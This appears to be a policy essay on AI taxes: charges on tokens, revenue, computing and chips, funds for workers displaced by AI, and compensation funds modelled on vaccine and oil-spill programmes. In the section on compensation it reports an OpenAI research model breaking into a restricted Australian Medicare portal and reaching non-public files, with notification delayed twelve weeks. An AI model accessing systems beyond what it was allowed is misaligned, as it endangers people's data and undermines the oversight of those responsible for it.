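In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) suggest relying on companies' own claims, so that a company that advertised an AI product would owe tax on it. This would be simple to administer, but companies could avoid the tax by dropping the word "AI" from their advertising. Faivre and Cen see some benefit in this, since fewer companies would exaggerate how much AI they use.

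### Charging for computing power

A charge on computing power can cover training as well as inference, and it can apply to AI that a company never sells. Faivre and Cen consider taxing purchases of data centre computing, either by the hour or as a percentage of the price. A large company could avoid such a tax by running its own data centres, while a start-up that rents servers would have to pay.

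The *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the Democratic staff of the US Senate Finance Committee, would tax the gross receipts of data centre operators in the United States at a low single-digit rate. The government would also calculate minimum receipts from the data centre's costs and tax whichever amount was higher, so the largest operators and customers could not avoid the tax by charging themselves an artificially low price.

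Suppose the rules attribute $100 million a year to a data centre's buildings and equipment and $50 million to electricity, wages and other expenses. With a 10% profit markup, minimum receipts are $165 million. If the company's own AI division pays the data centre only $80 million, a 2% tax comes to $3.3 million rather than $1.6 million. The staff left the actual markup and rate open. They would exempt small data centres that serve only a company's own workforce, if the company does not sell AI or cloud services.

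Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A 3% charge on that spending would raise about $300 million. Raising the $510 million from the revenue example would require a rate of about 5.1%.

Computing is also an inconsistent measure of AI work, because memory and the connections between chips affect how fast a model runs. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A charge per calculation would therefore have fallen relative to the amount of work the chips could do.

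### Charging for chips

Chips are easier to count than calculations, but they keep getting more powerful. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips known as TPUs than in the quarter before, and their total computing output doubled. A fixed levy per chip would have raised about 65% more money from twice as much computing. A levy set as a percentage of the price would partly correct for this if more powerful chips cost more.

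A chip charge also applies only when someone buys the chip. The owner of a server that runs all day pays no more than the owner of one that is mostly idle, just as light copiers pay the same levy as heavy ones. Companies pay no new charge on chips they already own, so they might keep them longer even if new ones would use less electricity for the same work. The effect could be considerable if the charge were high, because servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

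Many economists dislike charges on computing and chips because they discourage investment. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare a computing tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid role on Anthropic's economic advisory council, which had no say in the analysis.) Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that such a tax would discourage the investments that make AI cheaper for everyone.

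This objection is strong if the aim is only to raise money, but weaker if the aim is to reduce the strain that data centres put on electricity and water supplies, because the government then wants fewer or more efficient data centres. In that case, Faivre and Cen suggest charging for electricity and water directly.

### Open models, in-house use and foreign suppliers

A company can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters have been published, and run it on its own computers. Nobody bills the company for tokens, so there is no sale on which to charge a levy. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that ran on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

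Faivre and Cen doubt that many companies would develop AI from scratch to avoid a low tax, but companies could avoid it by running an open model instead. The biggest users would have the most reason to do so. A company that spends $50,000 a year on AI would save only $5,000 from avoiding a 10% charge, which would hardly pay for a server, while one that spends $50 million would save $5 million and could hire a team to run the model.

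Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and ways to monitor how companies use them. That might work for data centres, but it would be excessive for home computers with good graphics cards. Cuban would exempt open-source models and AI that runs on personal devices.

Casar's bill would charge the company that uses an open model, but only if it does so to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). That purpose may be easy to show after a round of layoffs, but it is much harder to show if a company grows for several years without hiring anyone.

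AI developers also use their own models without selling access to them. A search company might use one to choose which advertisements to show, and earn money from the advertisers. Casar's revenue measure includes certain transactions with affiliated companies, which partly solves this, but a company that does everything in one legal entity has no such transactions. A charge on computing with minimum receipts would be more effective here.

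Foreign suppliers are easier to charge on their sales than on their data centres. Many governments already make foreign sellers of digital services collect tax from local customers, and a charge on AI sales could use the same system. A data centre tax is not tied to the customer in this way. The Senate staff proposed taxing data centres in space but had not decided how to treat data centres abroad that serve Americans.

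A small country may struggle to enforce a charge against a foreign company with no staff or property there. It may also face pressure from the company's home government. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and they suggest that groups of countries act together.

### When the customer is a business

Korinek and Lockwood would apply token taxes to consumer chatbots but exempt sales to businesses, and Irwin and colleagues adopt the same rule. One reason is that a charge on every sale builds up along a supply chain. Suppose a developer sells access to a model for $100, a software company turns it into a customer service tool that it sells for $200, and a call centre uses the tool to sell an automated service for $300. If all three sales count as AI revenue, a 3% charge comes to $3, $6 and $9, for a total of $18, or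 6% of the final price. A single company that did everything itself would pay only $9, so the charge would encourage companies to merge or bring work in-house.

A charge on business inputs can also lead companies to choose a more expensive way of working. If AI can do a job for $98 and the next best method costs $100, a 3% charge raises the cost of AI to $100.94. The company chooses the other method, society uses up $2 more in resources, and the government collects nothing. (If the other method is human labour, payroll taxes may already have tilted the choice towards AI, and the charge could partly correct for this.)

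Value-added tax avoids both problems. Businesses get back the VAT they pay on their purchases, and the final customer pays VAT on the full price. When an insurer uses AI to handle claims, the value of that AI is part of the price of the policy. If VAT covers the policy, the government still taxes the AI when the customer buys the policy. A token tax with a business exemption never taxes that AI, because the insurer is exempt and the customer doesn't buy tokens.

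The exemption would remove most of the base, since companies such as Anthropic sell mainly to businesses. If businesses accounted for 80% of Anthropic's $17 billion in quarterly revenue, $3.4 billion would remain, and a 3% charge would raise $102 million instead of $510 million. The government would need a rate of 15% to raise the original sum, and consumers would probably buy less as a result. Consumers could also claim to be businesses, and a self-employed translator who uses one subscription for both work and planning holidays would have a reasonable case.

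Steyer's tax would do the opposite and charge large companies' use of AI but not consumers'. This would keep most of the tax base, but it would also keep the problems that the exemption is meant to prevent. Casar defends taxing business use because AI sales would grow as unemployment grew, whereas corporate profits might be unrelated to AI. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation prefers that governments with a VAT extend it to digital services it does not yet cover. This would be simpler than a new token tax, but it would raise little from businesses' AI purchases, because businesses could claim the tax back.

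## Using an AI charge to support displaced workers

American politicians and executives have proposed several AI charges to pay for jobs, training or cash for people who lose their work to AI. None is law. They differ most in when the government would spend the money and who would get it.

### Five proposals

The most detailed proposal is the House bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced on 6 August. Its tax on tokens or AI revenue would start at 2% or 3% and rise once unemployment passed 5%. According to PRIA's summary, the bill measures unemployment by U-4, which is broader than the headline rate because it also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them.

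The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and charities to hire people in 17 fields, such as childcare and housing. Each job would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, good health insurance and 12 weeks of paid leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could go to training each year.

The bill differs somewhat from the plan Casar set out in May. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) proposed measuring both tokens and computing power, and charging big corporations a higher rate than individuals. The House referred the bill to two committees. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

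Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI dividend" while running for Congress. According to Bores's *AI Is Moving Fast*, payments would begin only after a lasting fall in the share of people in the labour force, a squeeze on wages in affected industries, or fast productivity growth without matching job growth. A memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) calls the plan "an insurance policy". Bores lost the Democratic primary in June (Strauss, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*, 2026).

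In *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era*, Steyer (2026) promised to put his token tax to California's voters. The revenue would go into a state wealth fund, and part of it would pay for a guaranteed job for every Californian affected by AI. He too lost in the June primary (Washington, 2026, *In California, a Former Biden Official Will Face Fox News Personality*), and Xavier Becerra won the governor's race in November (CBS News, 2026, *Democrat Xavier Becerra wins California governor's race*).

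Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, thinks it is too early to decide how to help displaced workers. His *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* suggests a surcharge on token charges, for example 10%, which the government would hold in a separate fund reserved for those workers. Amodei's 3% proposal is the vaguest of the five. Osmonbekov quotes him as saying only that the money could be "redistributed in some way".

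| Proposal | Charge | When spending starts | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill | Higher of 2% of token value and 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Once the programme is running | Public-interest jobs, some training |
| Bores | "Modest" token tax, share warrants, changes to business taxes | After an economic trigger | Cash, training, AI oversight |
| Steyer | "A fraction of a cent" per unit of data | Once voters approve it | Jobs guarantee, public investment |
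| Weinberg | 10% of token charges, as an example | When Congress decides | Displaced workers, in a form to be settled later |
| Amodei | 3% of revenue from model use | Open | Open |

Other members of Congress have proposed different charges. Senator Mark Kelly's bill of September 2026 combines AI taxes with taxes on digital advertising (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would charge AI infrastructure and deliberately exempt AI use.

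### Taxes on wages and taxes on AI

Suppose an AI system that costs $50,000 a year can do a job as well as an employee who earns $50,000 a year. The employer also owes 7.65% of the wage in Social Security and Medicare taxes, so the employee costs $53,825 and the employer chooses the AI. A 7.65% charge on the AI would make the two costs equal. Economists call a tax neutral if it doesn't influence such choices, and Irwin and colleagues define a robot tax as one that restores neutrality between human and automated labour.

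Weinberg chose 10% partly because he estimates employers' payroll taxes at about that rate. That estimate is a little high for most salaries, though employers also pay for unemployment insurance.

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, estimates that the overall effective tax rate is between 25.5% and 33.5% for labour, but only about 5% for equipment and software after the tax cuts of 2017. The advantage for equipment comes from payroll taxes, which machines don't incur, and from rules that let a company immediately deduct the full price of a server and also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it. Companies can write off wages as well as AI investments, so Bores describes the imbalance badly in complaining that they can write off AI investments while they pay extra taxes on workers.

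The example also leaves out the people who make the AI. The AI's price covers the salaries of engineers and data centre staff, and their employers have already paid payroll tax on those salaries. A charge equal to the full payroll tax would therefore tax part of the work twice. The size of that part depends on how much of the price goes to wages rather than to profit or hardware.

Governments have their own reason to care about the imbalance. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, as Ramzanali notes, and in 2026 payroll taxes were due to raise $1.8 trillion, against $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to an official estimate in Bloomberg Government. Raising taxes on the remaining wages would not necessarily fill the gap. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

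maximum = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5, wage taxes can raise at most 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, and at most 18% when it receives 80%.

### Raising money and slowing replacement

Casar wants his tax to fund jobs and to slow job losses, and he calls slower adoption of AI "a feature as much as a bug". These aims conflict. In the example above, a 3% charge raises the cost of the AI to $51,500. The company still replaces the employee, and the government collects $1,500 but loses the taxes on a $50,000 salary. A 10% charge raises the cost to $55,000, so the employee keeps the job and the government collects nothing from the AI.

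If the AI costs only $5,000, neither rate saves the job. The charge can change the decision only while the two costs are close, and that period may be short. If AI prices fell 13-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, a 10% charge would delay the moment when AI became cheaper than the employee by ln(1.1)/ln(13) of a year, or about two weeks. A 3% charge would delay it by about four days. Even if prices fell only threefold a year, a 10% charge would delay it by about a month.

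Once a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, contracts, habit and doubts about quality probably delay layoffs far more than the tax would. At the proposed rates, these charges are mainly a way to raise money. A government that wanted to give workers more time would need a much higher charge or a different tool, such as a longer notice period before layoffs.

### What optimal-tax models recommend

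Public finance economists usually advise against taxing machines. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government with a full set of other taxes should let companies choose the cheapest way to produce things and tax what people earn or consume, because this leaves more output to share.

Real governments lack some of those other taxes. They can tax high incomes more than low ones, but they can't easily tax a warehouse clerk less than a nurse on the same pay on the grounds that robots threaten only the clerk's job. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, models an economy where robots replace routine workers. Young people can train for other work, but older routine workers can't. A robot tax keeps up the older workers' wages, so the best policy in the model taxes robots while these workers are still working. Once they retire, the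 best rate is zero, because a permanent tax would only encourage young people to enter occupations that robots were about to take over.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning make fewer assumptions about the economy in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023). Their tax formula depends mainly on how a technology changes wages at different income levels. With estimates for industrial robots in the United States, it gives a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. They find that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

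Casar's starting rates happen to fall within this range, but a tax on the value of a robot is not comparable with a yearly tax on AI sales. His rate also rises, while the rates in both models fall. A rising rate is easier to defend as a way to fund more jobs when more people need them than as a way to correct companies' choice between people and machines.

It is also unclear whether the results carry over from robots to AI. Industrial robots mostly replaced people on modest wages. If AI mostly replaces well-paid lawyers and programmers, a tax that protects their salaries could increase wage inequality. By Costinot and Werning's reasoning, the best policy might then be no tax or even a subsidy. Shareholders' gains would still be a reason for a tax, though more likely one on shareholders than on AI.

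Korinek and Lockwood mainly advise on what to tax. They would rely on consumption taxes while people are still the main consumers. In the longer term, they think it may become desirable to tax the resources that highly capable AI systems accumulate.

### Nobody keeps a register of displaced workers

A songwriter who wants a share of the private copying levy joins SACEM and registers her songs. The society may misjudge how often people copy them, but it knows that the songs exist and whom to pay. Nobody keeps a similar list of people who have lost work to AI, and one would be hard to draw up.

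Suppose a call centre with 100 employees loses a large client, installs an AI system and dismisses 30 people. The lost client might explain all 30 dismissals, or the centre might have kept 20 of those people without the AI. Even the employer may not know how many dismissals the AI caused. AI may also harm people who were never dismissed. Irwin and colleagues cite research in which AI seemed to hurt people early in their careers but not experienced workers in the same occupations. A graduate whom the call centre would otherwise have hired has no former employer to name on a claim form.

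Employers' reports would help only if employers had no reason to distort them. A company may blame AI for layoffs that followed bad management, since this sounds better to investors. If blaming AI raised its taxes, the same company would attribute the layoffs to restructuring. The House bill's sponsors know the evidence is thin. In June two of them proposed an official study of AI's effects on jobs since 2022, and Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026) argues that Congress needs reliable data on where jobs are disappearing.

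### Proving the cause

The United States has already tried tying aid for displaced workers to the cause of their job loss. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers displaced by imports. A group of at least three workers, their union or their employer could petition the Labor Department, where an investigator decided whether imports or the movement of work abroad had contributed importantly to the layoffs. Workers in an approved group could get retraining and extended income support. The department's authority to approve new groups lapsed in July 2022.

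Few of the people hurt by imports got much from Trade Adjustment Assistance. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas and found that government payments rose by about $58 per resident for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker. Only 23 cents of that came from the program, while about $8 came from disability insurance. Many workers never filed a petition, and many in approved groups never claimed their benefits.

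Evaluations of those who did take part disagree. Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits, and found that the participants still earned less in the fourth year. They had spent much of the earlier period in training instead of work. But people who enter such a programme may already have worse prospects, in ways the records don't show.

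Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) uses a better comparison. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, so similar workers got different answers partly by chance. Those whose petitions were approved earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. This is the more convincing evidence that the help was worth having. But the comparison was possible only because approval depended partly on which investigator handled the petition, and that inconsistency is a problem for any scheme that requires proof of what caused a job loss.

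Job losses would be harder to trace to AI than to imports, which customs officers count at the border. An investigator would have to work out what a company's software did and what its managers would have done without it.

Private copying levies avoid this problem by presuming that private buyers make copies. Similarly, a law could list occupations in which employment had fallen sharply as AI use grew, and presume that anyone dismissed from one of them had lost the job to AI. If AI had caused 60 of every 100 dismissals among translators, the fund would also pay 40 people who would have lost their jobs anyway. That seems a smaller mistake than turning away many of the 60 for lack of proof, since all 100 are out of work. The presumption would still not help the graduate, or a translator dismissed a year before the occupation was listed.

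The House bill needs no presumption because it pays employers to create jobs, so nobody has to establish why an applicant is unemployed. But a city may spend a grant on a teaching assistant it would have hired anyway. The new jobs may also be in childcare, paying a dismissed programmer a fraction of their old salary.

### A rate that rises with unemployment

The bill has its own formulas for setting the rate when unemployment exceeds 5%, but a simpler rule shows the difficulty. Suppose AI companies have $200 billion a year in taxable revenue and pay a charge of 3% when unemployment is 5% or lower, plus one percentage point for each point above that. In a labour force of 170 million, each point is 1.7 million people. A public job costs $50,000 a year, including insurance and supervision.

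| Unemployment | Charge | Revenue | Extra people out of work | Revenue per person | Cost of a job for each | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | $8 billion | 1.7 million | $4,706 | $85 billion | $77 billion |
| 8% | 6% | $12 billion | 5.1 million | $2,353 | $255 billion | $243 billion |
| 10% | 8% | $16 billion | 8.5 million | $1,882 | $425 billion | $409 billion |

The charge doubles between the first row and the last, but the number of people who need help grows fivefold, so there is less money for each person. At 8% unemployment, the fund could pay for 240,000 jobs, fewer than one for every 20 people who need help.

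AI revenue would probably grow if AI were causing the unemployment, and supporters count on this. In the sponsors' press release, issued by Rep. Greg Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth says the tax will raise little if the predictions of mass job loss are wrong. But even if taxable revenue tripled to $600 billion, the 6% charge would raise only $36 billion. Paying for all 5.1 million jobs at that revenue would require a 42.5% charge, which would lead customers to buy less.

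Saving in advance would help more. Weinberg's 10% would raise $20 billion a year from the original base, or $100 billion in five years before interest. That would pay for two million jobs for one year. Keeping the money for its purpose would be difficult because one Congress can't bind the next. Finland's government, for example, halved its payments to rightsholders despite a law that required fair compensation. Federal trust funds normally lend their money to the Treasury, which spends it, so the government would have to tax or borrow when the workers needed the money.

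A trigger based on unemployment also reacts to recessions that AI didn't cause. In the spring of 2020 the pandemic pushed the American unemployment rate above 14%, and the example's rule would have raised the charge to more than 12%. The House bill would deal with the worst cases by letting the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in extraordinary emergencies. The trigger could also miss harm that AI does cause, which is harder to fix. If AI lowers wages or pushes people into early retirement, unemployment may hardly move. Bores's triggers cover wages and labor force participation, but officials would have to decide whether AI was responsible.

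### General taxes or a public shareholding

In the Tax Policy Center article *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel object that politicians are arguing about which AI tax to adopt before they have agreed what it is for. If the purpose is to support people without work, the government doesn't need to tax AI in particular. Profits from AI end up as somebody's income, and people eventually spend much of that income, so broader taxes can reach it without anyone defining a token. Gordon and Patel would concentrate on income from capital, according to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP. The options include higher taxes on companies, capital gains and wealth.

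The best argument for funding this support with a broad consumption tax instead of an AI charge is the size of the base. Americans spend more than $20 trillion a year on consumption. A 1% tax on half of that would raise $100 billion, while a charge on the $200 billion in AI revenue would need a 50% rate to raise as much. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, prefers consumption taxes and a reform of unemployment insurance because they make sense whether or not AI destroys many jobs. Unemployment insurance also has most of the administrative systems that a new fund would lack. State offices already have records of who has lost a job and what it paid, and they don't need to determine whether automation caused the loss.

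However, displaced workers pay consumption taxes too, and the economists who favour such taxes admit they would be unpopular in the United States. An AI charge would at least be collected from a visible group that many voters are happy to tax. That advantage may matter if Congress would never pass a better tax.

The government could also collect the charge in shares. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that AI companies pay a tax in newly issued stock. They cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, which would then own half the company. Because the tax doesn't depend on sales, it gives the company no direct reason to raise its prices. But investors may put less money into new AI companies if they expect them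 to be taxed the same way.

Senator Bernie Sanders turned the idea into a bill in June 2026 that would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. According to Fortune (2026), Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% dividend to pay every American $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. But the dividend is doubtful because the leading AI companies have been losing money, and the fund might have to sell shares to pay people.

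The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* justifies the payment by describing AI as a public resource made from people's books, songs, conversations and ideas. On this view everyone is a kind of rightsholder, so no register or proof that AI caused a job loss is needed. But $1,000 replaces 2% of a $50,000 salary. If the same $340 billion went to the 5.1 million people in the example, each would get about $66,700.

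Bores would use warrants, which give the government the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the warrant's price is $500 and the shares reach $900, the government gains $400 per share. If the shares stay below $500, it gains nothing. He expects share prices to rise that far only if AI replaces a great deal of human labour, so the money would arrive when people needed it. But it may not arrive if competition is strong. Many people could lose their jobs mostly to cheap open-weight models, while the companies in the government's portfolio earned very little.

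## Using an AI charge to compensate people harmed by AI

When people harmed by AI know which company caused the damage, they can sue it, and a fund paid for by the whole industry would add little. A fund is more useful when nobody can identify the company or when the company cannot pay.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI notified the agency Services Australia twelve weeks later, on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The breach could have been much worse,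 since Medicare handles the health data of more than 27 million people (*An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?*, VicNews, 2026).

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). By November his government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

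A compensation fund would have been of little use in this case. Suppose the government spent $2 million investigating the breach and securing the portal. It knows to bill OpenAI, which can afford to pay. A court would still need a legal basis for the claim, and establishing one may not be simple when no employee ordered the act. If a levy on all AI companies had covered the $2 million instead, OpenAI's competitors would have paid part of it.

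The twelve-week delay does show a weakness of liability. A company that reports its own agent's break-in gives the victim evidence for a lawsuit, so it has a reason to stay quiet. A fund that pays victims no matter who is at fault weakens that reason. A duty to report addresses the problem more directly. Australian laws due from 2027 may include one, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

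### When nobody can name the company

Suppose a pensioner sends $5,000 to a caller who has cloned her grandson's voice. She can prove the loss, and perhaps also that the voice was synthetic. But she cannot recover the money through ordinary liability, because the caller has vanished and any of dozens of tools could have produced the voice.

In other cases the company is known, but it is unclear which people its AI harmed. Suppose hospitals use AI to screen scans, and 100 patients learn too late that they have cancer. Without the software, doctors would have caught 30 of these cases in time, but nobody can tell which 30. Each patient can show only a 30% chance that the software caused their late diagnosis. A court that requires them to show it was more likely than not the cause will reject all 100 claims, and the developer will pay nothing for 30 injuries. A fund could pay every patient 30%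 of their loss.

Some harm is spread too thinly to compensate individuals for it. If AI-written articles make the news slightly less reliable, everyone loses a little, but too little to support a claim. Money from a charge could still fund something that helps everyone, such as public broadcasting, but that would be public spending rather than compensation.

### A charge on every dose

The best-known fund financed by a charge on a product is the US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). It is a no-fault fund, so it pays injured people without requiring proof of negligence.

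The money comes from an excise tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25. A person who believes a vaccine injured them files a petition against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. One of eight special masters, court officers who work much like judges, decides the case.

Petitioners still have to show that the vaccine caused the injury, but an official table makes this easier for some. It lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which the first symptoms must appear. If a case matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine was the cause unless someone proves another cause (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). Other petitioners must present a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

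Anyone who wants more than $1,000 from a manufacturer must go through the programme first. A petitioner who accepts its award gives up the right to sue. One who rejects it may go to court, but the law generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects.

People had filed 30,096 petitions by 1 August 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that helps run the programme. Of the 26,670 petitions decided, 13,310 qualified for compensation and 13,360 did not. The programme had paid out $5.67 billion. A case takes two to three years on average, and more than 3,400 were pending in September 2025, or over 425 per special master.

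Petitioners still use lawyers even though they do not have to prove negligence. The programme pays reasonable legal fees, often even for petitioners who lose, and in the 2025 fiscal year fees and costs came to $63.8 million, or 31% of everything it paid. About 60% of compensated cases end in a settlement in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Awards averaged about $138,000, which may justify this much legal work, but the pensioner's $5,000 would not. An AI fund for small losses would need a short form and fixed payments, and it would have to tolerate some false claims.

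The tax also has little to do with how often each vaccine leads to a payment. Among petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, the programme compensated about 3.1 people per million doses of flu vaccine and 1.2 per million doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which carries three times the tax. These rates don't account for the size of each payment, and an injured infant may need care for life. The overall tax rate also looks too high. The trust fund held $4.70 billion on 30 November 2025, enough for almost 23 years of payments at the 2025 level. In the first two months of that fiscal year, it earned $30.5 million from investments and $18.3 million from the tax. Congress could have cut the tax, or raised the $250,000 limits on payments for a death and for pain and suffering.

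A table of AI injuries would be harder to write than the vaccine table. Researchers can compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones, and a vaccine stays much the same for years, whereas AI companies replace models within months. The table would also be open to political pressure. The health secretary added certain shoulder injuries to the vaccine table in 2017. A January 2021 rule removed them, but a later secretary reversed that rule.

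A nominally no-fault fund can also pay almost none of its claimants. Claims over Covid-19 vaccines go to a separate federal programme for emergency countermeasures. By 1 June 2026, that programme had received 14,760 claims and decided 8,004, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had found 149 eligible and paid 90.

### A charge on every barrel

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for immediate clean-up and certain losses after an oil spill, and the government then tries to recover the money from whoever caused the spill. Congress began taxing oil for the fund in 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons in Alaska.

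The tax was nine cents a barrel until it expired on 31 December 2025, as the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) announced. It had lapsed twice before, once for more than eleven years. The fund can operate without the tax for now. It held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, and its interest that year, $362 million, exceeded its recent spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025).

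Recovery from polluters brings in only about $7 million to $14 million a year, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*. In nearly half of spills, officials cannot identify the source or a responsible party. Other spills come from abandoned or uninsured facilities, and polluters generally don't have to pay costs above their legal liability limit.

The fund could not have covered the costs of the worst American oil spill. It may spend at most $1.5 billion on one incident, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 cost BP and other companies about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, roughly 45 times as much. The victims were fortunate that BP was responsible, because a small drilling company could not have paid that much.

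The oil spill fund is a better model for AI than the vaccine programme, because the pensioner would get her money quickly and the company would still owe it if investigators ever traced the voice. But the tax authority decided in 2011 that crude oil from oil sands is not taxable, even though the fund pays to clean it up. An AI fund would probably have a similar gap, because a charge on AI sales would miss open-weight models that people run on their own computers, and swindlers have good reason to prefer those.

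### What a flat levy does to safety spending

Suppose two developers each earn $1 billion a year and pay a 1% levy, or $10 million each, into a fund that compensates victims. One of them expects its products to cause $10 million of harm a year. It could cut that to $2 million by spending $3 million on safety, which is worth doing because it prevents $8 million of harm. Whether the developer does it depends on who pays for the harm.

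| Rule | Yearly cost without the safety spending | Yearly cost with it | Gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy replaces liability | $10 million | $13 million | −$3 million |
| Full liability, no levy | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Levy, and the fund recovers half the harm from the developer | $15 million | $14 million | $1 million |
| Levy on top of full liability | $20 million | $15 million | $5 million |

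If the levy replaces liability, being careful costs the developer $3 million and saves it nothing. If the second developer has already made the same changes, it still pays $10 million, so it is in effect paying for its competitor's carelessness.

Adjusting the levy each year to match total claims would make prevention worthwhile only in a small industry. With two equal companies, a developer that spent $3 million to prevent $8 million of harm would cut each company's levy by $4 million. With ten, its own levy would fall by only $800,000.

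The fund can restore the incentive by recovering money from the company responsible, if it does so often enough. In this example, it must recover more than 37.5% of the harm for the safety spending to pay for itself. Identifying those responsible in just over half of cases, as the Coast Guard does, might be enough, but only if they then pay for nearly all the harm.

Adding a levy to liability keeps the full incentive that liability creates, and the levy can be much lower than 1%. If victims can trace three quarters of the harm and sue for it, the fund has to cover only the rest. If one developer causes $10 million of harm and the other $2 million, the fund pays $3 million, or 0.15% of their combined revenue. The safety spending would still save the careless developer $6 million in lawsuits, for a net gain of $3 million.

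A government could also vary the levy with risk, as insurers do with premiums. If inspectors could measure expected harm exactly, the developer's charge would fall from $10 million to $2 million, and the developer would gain the full $5 million. If the rating reflected only half of the improvement, the gain would shrink to $1 million. Developers would also learn to spend on whatever the inspectors measured.

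### Catastrophes that nobody can price

Liability deters a company only up to the amount the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. A $10 million precaution that halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $25 million but save the developer only $2.5 million, so a developer that cares only about money won't take it.

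Compulsory insurance for the full $50 billion would solve this if insurers could set the right premium. Suppose 20 developers operate for ten years without a catastrophe, which gives 200 company-years of experience. The chance of such a record is 82% if each developer's yearly risk is one in a thousand, and still 13% if it is one in a hundred. The fair premium is $50 million a year in the first case and $500 million in the second, and insurers can't tell from the record which is right. The record is even less useful in practice, because a developer's next model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

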